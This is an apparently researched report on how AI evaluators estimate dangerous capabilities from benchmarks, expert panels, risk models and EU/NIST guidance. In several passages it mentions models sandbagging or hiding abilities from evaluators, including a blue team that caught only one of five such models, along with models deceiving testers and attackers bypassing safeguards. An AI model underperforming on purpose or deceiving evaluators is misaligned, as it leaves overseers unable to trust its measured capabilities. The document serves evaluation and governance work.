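ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates the demands of 16,108 items on 18 scales. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the method, a language model uses a written rubric to give each item a level on every scale. Evaluators then test an AI model on the items and work out how its success rate falls as each demand increases, which gives a profile with a separate ability for each scale. To predict how the model will do on a new task, they label the task's demands and compare them with the profile.

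Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on a scale for specialist knowledge and 2 on a scale for multi-step reasoning, where ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A new task needs knowledge at level 3 and reasoning at level 5. The model will probably fail, and its abilities suggest that reasoning would be the cause. A developer could infer that giving the model a way to plan and check its work would help more than giving it more facts.

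This is the strongest case for rating danger from static items. The labels don't depend on which other models took the test, whereas ordinary item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of a population of test takers. If the predictions are good enough, evaluators could also estimate performance on a hazardous task from harmless questions with similar demands, without publishing sensitive questions or running a dangerous experiment.

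ADeLe's predictions may not hold for hazardous tasks. Its scales cover general abilities, and predicting performance beyond the original benchmark doesn't show that it can predict how much a model would help someone with a weapon. The extension to tendencies also used harmless questions with three options each. To test the method on hazardous tasks, researchers could label the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test or the biology tasks in *ABC-Bench*, predict each model's results from its profile, and compare them with the real ones. They would need to include models of very different strengths, because it is easy to predict that the best models usually succeed.

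Long tasks create another difficulty because labels for the individual steps of a practice attack don't capture the chance of a mistake somewhere along the way or the model's ability to recover from one. A scale for task length might capture the chance of a mistake, but static items don't test recovery.

Weak elicitation makes the profile understate a model's ability, as it does any other ability estimate. If a bare prompt makes the model fail level 4 items that it could otherwise solve, the profile and every prediction based on it will be too low. Evaluators can also use the profile to spot possible refusals or sandbagging. Either may be the cause if a model can handle level 4 reasoning in mathematics but fails virology questions that require level 2 reasoning and little specialist knowledge. The evaluator would still have to find out which, and test the model again.

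### What experts make of a score

A statistical model can estimate ability, but a danger rating also needs a judgement about what that ability would do for an attacker. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked cybersecurity experts to make this judgement from results on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

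In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted emails to break into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and using the malware, given that the earlier steps have worked. They were told to assume that the group had bypassed a language model's safeguards or obtained its weights, and could use its full abilities in any way. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without a language model at 25%.

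The researchers chose five challenges, from easy to hard. For each one, the experts supposed that it was the hardest challenge the language model could solve, read a description of it, and wrote down a probability and their reasons. They then saw their colleagues' estimates, discussed them for five minutes and gave a final answer. There were two groups, each with people from both the public and private sectors. Averaging the published final estimates gives:

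| Hardest challenge the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the language models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. For the hardest challenge, individual estimates in Group A ranged from 70% to 75%, and everyone in Group B said 38%.

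The groups disagreed about what the challenges show. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. The same dispute about external validity arises with any static benchmark, and averaging the two groups' estimates doesn't settle it. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as human uplift studies.

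The published estimates for the three harder challenges also come from only five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Members of each group had discussed their answers, so the two 38% estimates in Group B aren't independent. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each challenge because they saw the challenges in order of difficulty. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree than for its percentages.

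Elicitation matters before the experts start, because someone has to decide which challenge is the hardest the model can solve. In the original Cybench tests, no model solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes without guidance. In a later government test with a custom scaffold, each of the five models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 challenges with first solve times up to 32 minutes. Three of the models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were in both tests. Interpolating between the averages for the first two challenges gives about a 29% chance of success for a limit of 11 minutes and about 33% for 32 minutes. The scaffold would therefore roughly double the estimated effect of the language model, from about four percentage points above the baseline to about eight.

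The experts also interpreted "can solve" differently. Some took it to mean solving the challenge once, while others assumed the model could do it consistently. A model that solves a challenge in one attempt out of ten would qualify only under the first interpretation.

A panel could take uncertainty about elicitation into account if someone asked it to. Suppose a model solves challenges up to 42 minutes with a basic scaffold. The experts might think there is a 50% chance that this is its limit, a 30% chance that attackers could get it to solve the 244-minute challenge, and a 20% chance that they could reach the 330-minute one. The averages across both groups for these challenges are 36%, 48% and 58%, so the overall estimate would be

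0.5 × 36% + 0.3 × 48% + 0.2 × 58% = 44%.

This is more cautious than reporting 36% as though the testing had been adequate. But the 50%, 30% and 20% are guesses about something the evaluator could largely find out by trying better scaffolds.

### From one step to yearly damage

Creating the malware is only one part of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, if 100 groups each make five attempts a year, with a 4% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI increases every quantity by 20%, the expected damage more than doubles, to $20.7 million. Modest errors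 in each estimate can therefore produce a large error in the total.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a state. They first estimated the damage without AI, then how each quantity would change with models that could solve increasingly hard tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. A simulation drew thousands of values from these estimates to produce a range of possible total damage.

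Nine human experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Murray and colleagues then checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. An expert could score 0.8 while disagreeing with everyone, because the correlation doesn't measure agreement between experts. A low correlation may mean that an expert was overconfident, though the group could also have been wrong.

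The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was one-third of the baseline for the same quantity, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was.

For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they asked to answer as five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, where human estimates were available for comparison, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

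The models suggest that AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, which were espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall probably comes from how it described uncertainty. The researchers calculate the mean of an uncertain quantity as

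(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate for some quantity has a most likely value of 2 and limits of 1 and 15, giving a mean of 4. If the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 2.2 and limits of 1.5 and 3, its mean is about 2.2. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by almost half because the new range leaves out the rare, very large values. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which could make AI seem to reduce the damage when only the shape of the estimate had changed.

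The largest relative increase from 2025 systems was for simple phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that estimate must come mostly from Claude's general knowledge. In the models, an AI system's level is also set by the hardest task it completes in a single attempt, whereas real attackers can try again. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will let others see exactly where they disagree, which seems a good reason to publish them, provided readers don't treat them as forecasts.

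### Language models as panel members

If language models could replace human experts, a developer could get a new risk estimate for every release. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this with panels of five simulated experts. In the full procedure, each panel member makes an estimate and gives reasons, another language model summarises the answers without identifying who gave them, and the panel members revise their estimates.

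Nobody knows the true chance that a future attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. Across three benchmarks, estimates from panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

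This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that they can predict attacks. A panel that correctly predicts an agent's 40% on Cybench may still misjudge how much the agent would help a criminal. The hidden rates also came from particular test setups, so a panel could predict a score very accurately even if weak elicitation had made that score too low.

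Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A developer that wants to rate an unreleased model can't give the panel a familiar name, so the panel may have much less information to work from. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow, and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

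Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the Cybench study with language models simulating the experts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 agreed with Group A more than Group B did, but this is not evidence that GPT-5.1 or Group A was right. If Group B had the better argument, a model that closely copied Group A would repeat Group A's mistake.

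Five simulated experts are also much less independent than five people. In the ransomware scenario, first estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points, and by only 0.5 after the personas had seen the summary. Estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A developer would learn more about an estimate's uncertainty by using several language models than by inventing more personas for one.

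A practical advantage of language model panels is that people can inspect their reasoning and rerun them. In the ransomware scenario, both panels gave surprisingly low ransom amounts. Their explanations showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the instructions, the 30% of victims who pay and the average payment of $550,000, to get $165,000, although the question asked for the amount when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

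An evaluator could rerun a panel in the same way each time a better scaffold produces a higher score. This would keep the risk estimate up to date with the latest score, but someone would still have to do the elicitation.

### Grades from a public index

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) turn test results into grades without an expert panel. EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, which they released in September 2026, grades 18 models using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The index covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A higher score means a safer model, and grades run from F− to A+.

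The researchers test each item in three forms. The first is the original, which they leave out of the grade because models may have seen it in training. The second changes the wording, tone or framing of the request, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. For the third, a language model writes a realistic situation around the request, with instructions for an AI assistant, documents and some pressure to complete the task. Fixed rules score the responses where possible, and two language models grade the rest.

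The average score gives equal weight to the reworded and agent forms. The worst-case score takes each item's lowest score across these forms, then averages across items. For example, if a model scores 100 on the reworded form of one item and 40 on its agent form, and the reverse on another item, it averages 70 on each form, but its worst-case score is 40.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Agent form | Average | Worst case |
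|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Rewording the questions changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points. Switching from the original to the agent form had a larger effect, ranging from a gain of 8 points to a loss of nearly 21 across all 18 models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B, for example, were almost level on the original questions but 22 points apart on the agent form.

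The results also depend on how scores are aggregated. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B had the same average, but Gemma's worst-case score was more than 14 points higher. Every model's worst-case score was between 14 and 37 points below its average. Some of this drop would occur even if the form of the question had no effect. A model that refuses each harmful request 90% of the time, at random, would refuse all of five versions only 59% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to wording, though the worst-case score is still informative about an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request.

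Users of the dashboard can also choose how much weight, *w*, to give to a model's general capability:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety score and *c* is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 50, and another has 70 and 20. With no weight on capability, the first scores 90 and the second 70. With a weight of one half, they score about 67 and 75, so the order reverses. Neither order is the correct one, because the right weight depends on how much harm a given level of capability could cause, which the index doesn't measure.

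Despite its name, the index mostly measures what models are willing to do. The grade for weapons of mass destruction comes from two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SOSBench. WMDP appears on the dashboard but doesn't count towards the grade. The cyberattack category includes tasks from AgentHarm, but the researchers didn't give the models the tools to carry them out, so those results show whether a model agrees to help, not whether it could succeed. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyberattacks. As with the defence scores in *FUSE*, a good grade may reflect a model's safeguards more than what someone could do with the model if those safeguards were removed.

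The worst-case rule would also be a poor way to rate capability from WMDP. The dashboard scores WMDP in reverse, so a correct answer counts against the model, and under the worst-case rule an item counts against the model if it answers any form of that item correctly. A model that guessed blindly among four options on each of five forms would have a 76% chance of at least one correct answer. DeepSeek's score of 1.2 out of 100 is therefore less alarming than it looks, because a model that knew no chemistry or biology would score only about 24.

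The rewritten items may not always test the same thing as the originals. A human rater compared 96 of them with the original requests and judged that 83% preserved the harm. Among the agent versions of requests about weapons of mass destruction, only five out of eight did. If a rewritten request is less harmful, a model that answers it could lose points for reasonable behaviour. Coverage is also uneven, because the loss-of-control category has only one benchmark, a set of questions about seeking power and siding with other AI systems. The overall grade appears to be a simple average of the four categories, so this benchmark would determine a quarter of it.

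The dashboard shows most of these choices, which is more than many leaderboards do. The researchers asked 21 people to explore it and answer a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent.

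## What official standards and company policies require

The EU AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with chemical and biological attacks and with large cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to meet these obligations. Its rules on testing are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reproduces online.

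Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and find another way to show that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those obligations, including with fines.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to focus on the most capable ones. A smaller model that is unusually good at virology might fall outside these rules.

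### The EU Code's two levels of testing

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life and carry out a full risk assessment before they put it on the market.

| | Lighter-touch tests | Full risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When | At trigger points that the company chooses and justifies | At least before release, and again when the company has to update its report on the model |
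| Must the tests meet Appendix 3? | No | Yes |
| Methods | Automated evaluations, for example | Methods that suit the model and the risk, including open-ended testing |
| Independent outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with two exceptions |

A trigger point could be a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development, or a larger inference budget. Suppose a company runs WMDP and some hacking questions each time the total compute used for training doubles. It can use a plain prompt and one attempt per question. The results help it decide whether to test more broadly or deeply, or to start the full assessment early.

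The Code requires a company to do the full assessment before release however low the early scores were, so a misleadingly low score can't end the inquiry, as it can when UK AISI tests in stages. Such a score could still mislead a company during development, when staff may already be using the model and the lighter tests may be the only recent ones. Companies can also reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so a full assessment may include evidence from older elicitation methods.

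A static benchmark can be part of either level. Measure 3.2 lists question sets and benchmarks among the methods for the full assessment, along with red-teaming and human uplift studies. A WMDP run that was acceptable as a quick check might need better prompts, more computation and repeated trials before the company could use it in the full assessment. The company would also have to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's capabilities, so fixed questions can't make up the whole assessment. But the Code doesn't require an uplift study or any other particular method listed in Measure 3.2.

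### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the Code's glossary defines. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free from errors in method. A company can support this by using large samples, repeating runs under different conditions, taking precautions against training on the test questions, and reading the model's outputs closely. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The company might let outsiders repeat the test, or give the code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

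For external validity, the results must be good enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The glossary's examples of suitable evidence are weaker than its definition. A company may document the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. After running WMDP, it could truthfully write that a real novice wouldn't have four options to choose from and would have to do the laboratory work. This would help a reader interpret the score, but it wouldn't make the score a better proxy. Since these are only examples, the AI Office could presumably ask for more, such as evidence that scores predict the results of a laboratory trial.

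Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Companies have to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix mentions test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. It also sets two minimum requirements:

1. The company must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario.
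2. It must match the context in which it expects people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

The first requirement varies with the scenario. If a criminal group could download the model, its members could fine-tune it, build a scaffold and run thousands of attempts, so the evaluators have to be able to do the same. If the scenario involves a novice with a chat subscription, good prompts and long conversations may be enough to match what the novice could do, though evaluators still have a general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques.

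The second requirement covers the company's own plans. It also covers products that people already build with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. A developer therefore can't test only the bare chat model when customers will obviously connect it to agent software.

The glossary defines best practice as whatever the developers of such models accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. So a company can't justify using a single plain prompt by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

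The Code is weaker in letting companies write the risk scenarios themselves. The more capable the attackers in a scenario, the more elicitation the company has to do, which gives it a reason to imagine less capable ones. The Code's rules on protecting a model's weights define a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, but Appendix 3.2 does not require companies to assume the same attacker when they test what the model can do. Companies must send the results of their risk modelling to the AI Office, which could object.

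Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They also need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is 160 hours for one person working eight hours a day. The whole blue team in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues had the same number of hours in the first phase, and it classified only one of five models correctly. A company would probably assign more people, but it could follow the appendix carefully and still miss a model that hides its abilities.

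Companies must also have qualified outside evaluators run tests to the same standard. One exception is that a company may proceed without them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Safety margins

Measure 4.1 requires companies to divide each main risk into measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. A benchmark cut-off is the easiest kind of tier to measure, and xAI and Magic have set thresholds this way. But a cut-off marks a level of capability only if the score comes from adequate elicitation.

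When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin for possible under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that fail. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so each company has to justify its own.

An elicitation experiment can help show how easily an attacker could close the gap between a model's score and a tier's threshold. Suppose a tier starts at a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model reaches 48% with the largest token budget the company tried. In UK AISI's illustration of its hacking results, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 points. At that rate, an attacker could close the 12-point gap with 2.2 more doublings, or a little under five times the budget per attempt. If an attempt cost $10 in the company's test, the attacker would need less than $50. The 12-point gap is therefore a smaller margin than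 it may seem, even before accounting for better scaffolds.

Anthropic was similarly cautious when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without clear evidence that the model needed them. A company that does this doesn't have to know exactly how much it has under-elicited the model, but it has to pay for safeguards that the model may not need.

The company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. It has to describe how it elicited the model's abilities and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. It also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal a badly broken prompt, but they have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing a problem that affects one answer in ten. The AI Office can ask for more. The public may see only a summary, and only if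 publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

A company has to update the report if the model gets new tools or more computation for each answer, or if better evaluation methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. These requirements partly address the problem that rule-out claims go out of date.

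### An exemption that depends on benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have their most direct effect under the Code when a company argues that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If the argument succeeds, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. It can also avoid some later obligations, such as giving independent evaluators free access after release.

The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have been on the market before the publication of the chapter or have passed a full assessment. The company also needs to know enough about how it works and how capable it is. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

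1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The elicitation requirements appear to apply even to "light-weight" benchmarks, because these have to follow Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3. The requirements matter a great deal in a comparison. If a company tested the reference model with a good scaffold and the new one with a bare prompt, it could exempt a more capable model by mistake.

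The company's comparison can also be wrong by chance. Suppose the reference model gets 70% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the new model gets 68%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 8.4 points worse to 4.4 points better. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such uncertainty.

The rule also gets stricter as a company adds benchmarks. If two models are equally capable and the company uses two independent benchmarks, the new model has a 25% chance of scoring lower on both. With ten benchmarks, the chance of scoring lower on all of them is about 0.1%. The allowance for negligible differences reduces this effect, but a company that wants the exemption still has a reason to run as few benchmarks as it can justify.

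Meta based its rating of Code World Model on a similar comparison. Code World Model scored lower than Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions but solved more of the 40 practical hacking challenges. If Meta had to meet this rule with Maverick as the reference, it could probably get the exemption more easily for biological and chemical risks than for cyberattacks, where it would have to argue that the difference was negligible or due to chance.

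### NIST's draft on benchmark testing

The United States has taken a less binding approach. NIST published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Other official guidance still cited the draft in July. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft. By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

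The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers automated benchmarks and divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, discusses the draft's practices at each stage.

At the first stage, the evaluator decides what the test is for. The draft says that high-stakes assessments may measure best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. To learn what a determined attacker could get from a model, an evaluator needs to measure the model's best performance, not its average over ordinary prompts.

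At the second stage, the evaluator designs the test with four principles in mind: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is the draft's name for elicitation. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same short budget keeps the comparison simple and the cost low, but it may understate what the best models can do. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation in the full assessment, whereas in NIST's draft the weight given to elicitation depends on the evaluator's objective.

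The third stage includes calculating uncertainty, sharing details and making qualified claims. For Beam's chemistry result, a qualified claim would be that the model scored 62.4% on WMDP when software compared the probabilities of the option letters and the model couldn't reason in writing. Saying that the model has limited ability to help with chemical weapons would not be a qualified claim.

NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and it asked for comments on when other methods are more useful. Princeton researchers think NIST's draft pays too little attention to reliability. They evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only marginally. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the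 number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

They are mostly concerned with companies that put AI agents to work, where an unreliable agent is a bad product. But unreliability is little reassurance when rating danger. Suppose two models each average 50% on ten hacking tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks, and the second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With five attempts at each task, the first model still solves five, but the second solves 9.7 on average. An attacker who can retry without alerting anyone would prefer the less consistent model, and an evaluator could identify it only by running the tasks repeatedly.

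In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations argue that automated benchmarks are not enough for high-stakes uses, which should also get human review, red-teaming and field testing. The Alliance had used the draft guidance to evaluate language models that recommend homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the first stage of an evaluation, because a well-run test can still miss the harms that matter most.

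The letter is about discrimination in areas such as housing and lending, but one of its findings also applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. When people checked the raw data, they found faults in the prompt template that the automated scoring had missed. A fault like that could make a capable model look harmless.

In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to combine several kinds of test in an assessment designed around their own needs. It is broader than AI 800-2 and is also voluntary.

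The US government runs tests that a public benchmark can't replace. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use material that had to be left out of WMDP.

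### The International Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Its July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's draft and adds detail on elicitation, including advice to tune on different questions from those used for the final score. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests.

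The Network leaves several subjects out of scope:

- red-teaming and tests of safeguards;
- tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them;
- assessment by experts in the subject;
- tests of a model's tendencies;
- human uplift studies;
- writing new evaluations;
- interpreting the results.

The last exclusion matters most for danger ratings, because the guidance has no advice on how to tell whether an accurate, well-documented score means that the model is dangerous. The Network suggests using automated tests as a baseline or for screening, alongside other methods. It also warns that evaluators who automate the grading may gradually shift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

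Its definition of elicitation is less demanding than Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code. Elicitation should bring out a model's abilities to a level relevant to the evaluator's purpose, which isn't always the model's upper limit. Evaluators choose whether to leave safeguards on, then record and justify the choice. An evaluator who wants to know how a customer service model normally performs can reasonably leave safeguards on, but someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs them off, or needs separate evidence that attackers couldn't get past them.

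Some of the advice involves a trade-off that a danger rating has to account for. For example, the Network recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, so that models can't look up the answers. But most attackers have internet access, so if a model scores 40% offline, the evaluator still needs to find out what it could do with a search engine, perhaps by using unpublished questions whose answers aren't online.

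Thorough testing is also expensive, and many outside evaluators have little money. The Network says it is still unclear whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, compares what eight developers had published with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The institute found descriptions of elicitation for three of them. In the summary below, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

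| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation or attempts | Cyber, weapons, alignment | Cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Scaffolds | Cyber | Where relevant | Cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Tools | Cyber, weapons | Cyber | Cyber |
| Prompt engineering | Weapons | Where relevant | Cyber, weapons |
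| Helpful-only versions | Weapons | Where relevant | None listed |

The institute summarises OpenAI's position as "where relevant". OpenAI reported using these techniques but didn't specify in which evaluations, so a reader can't tell whether a particular low score came from a helpful-only model or from one that might have refused.

The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. Those companies may have done elicitation without publishing it. All eight models date from 2025, so the table isn't evidence about their developers' latest releases.

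Even among the three companies that described their methods, the scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reported success within five attempts on a long virology test and OpenAI within 12 attempts on hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber evaluations. If one success counted as a pass, a model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt at every task would score 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50, and a reader who didn't know the number of attempts would think these scores came from three very different models.

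Google DeepMind's tests of AI research included 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so comparing them shows how performance depends on whether the same time is split into short or long attempts. Readers couldn't make this comparison from a report that gave only the total time.

Reflection's rating of Beam combined evidence of very different quality. Anyone with the necessary skill can download the model, fine-tune it and let it reason for as long as they like, but the WMDP chemistry test allowed neither fine-tuning nor unlimited reasoning. On its own, that test would fall well short of the requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the Code, whether or not the Code applies to Reflection. The "Limited" rating for chemical weapons therefore depends mostly on the company's other tests and the outside evaluation, and on how hard the people who ran them tried to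 elicit the model's abilities.

### What company policies promise

A company's safety framework is supposed to commit it to a procedure for future models, whereas a published test result shows only what it did once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

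The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would score only 39% on this part of the assessment, compared with 75% on governance. Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but they have fewer good examples to copy for setting thresholds.

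Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so even a perfectly elicited score might not determine what the company has to do. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The EU Code addresses this problem by requiring open-ended testing, because a fixed benchmark covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

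The frameworks give companies a lot of discretion. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common, even for decisions as important as pausing development. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. If each new model is allowed to be about as dangerous as those already available, small increases could add up to a large one without any company breaking its own rule.

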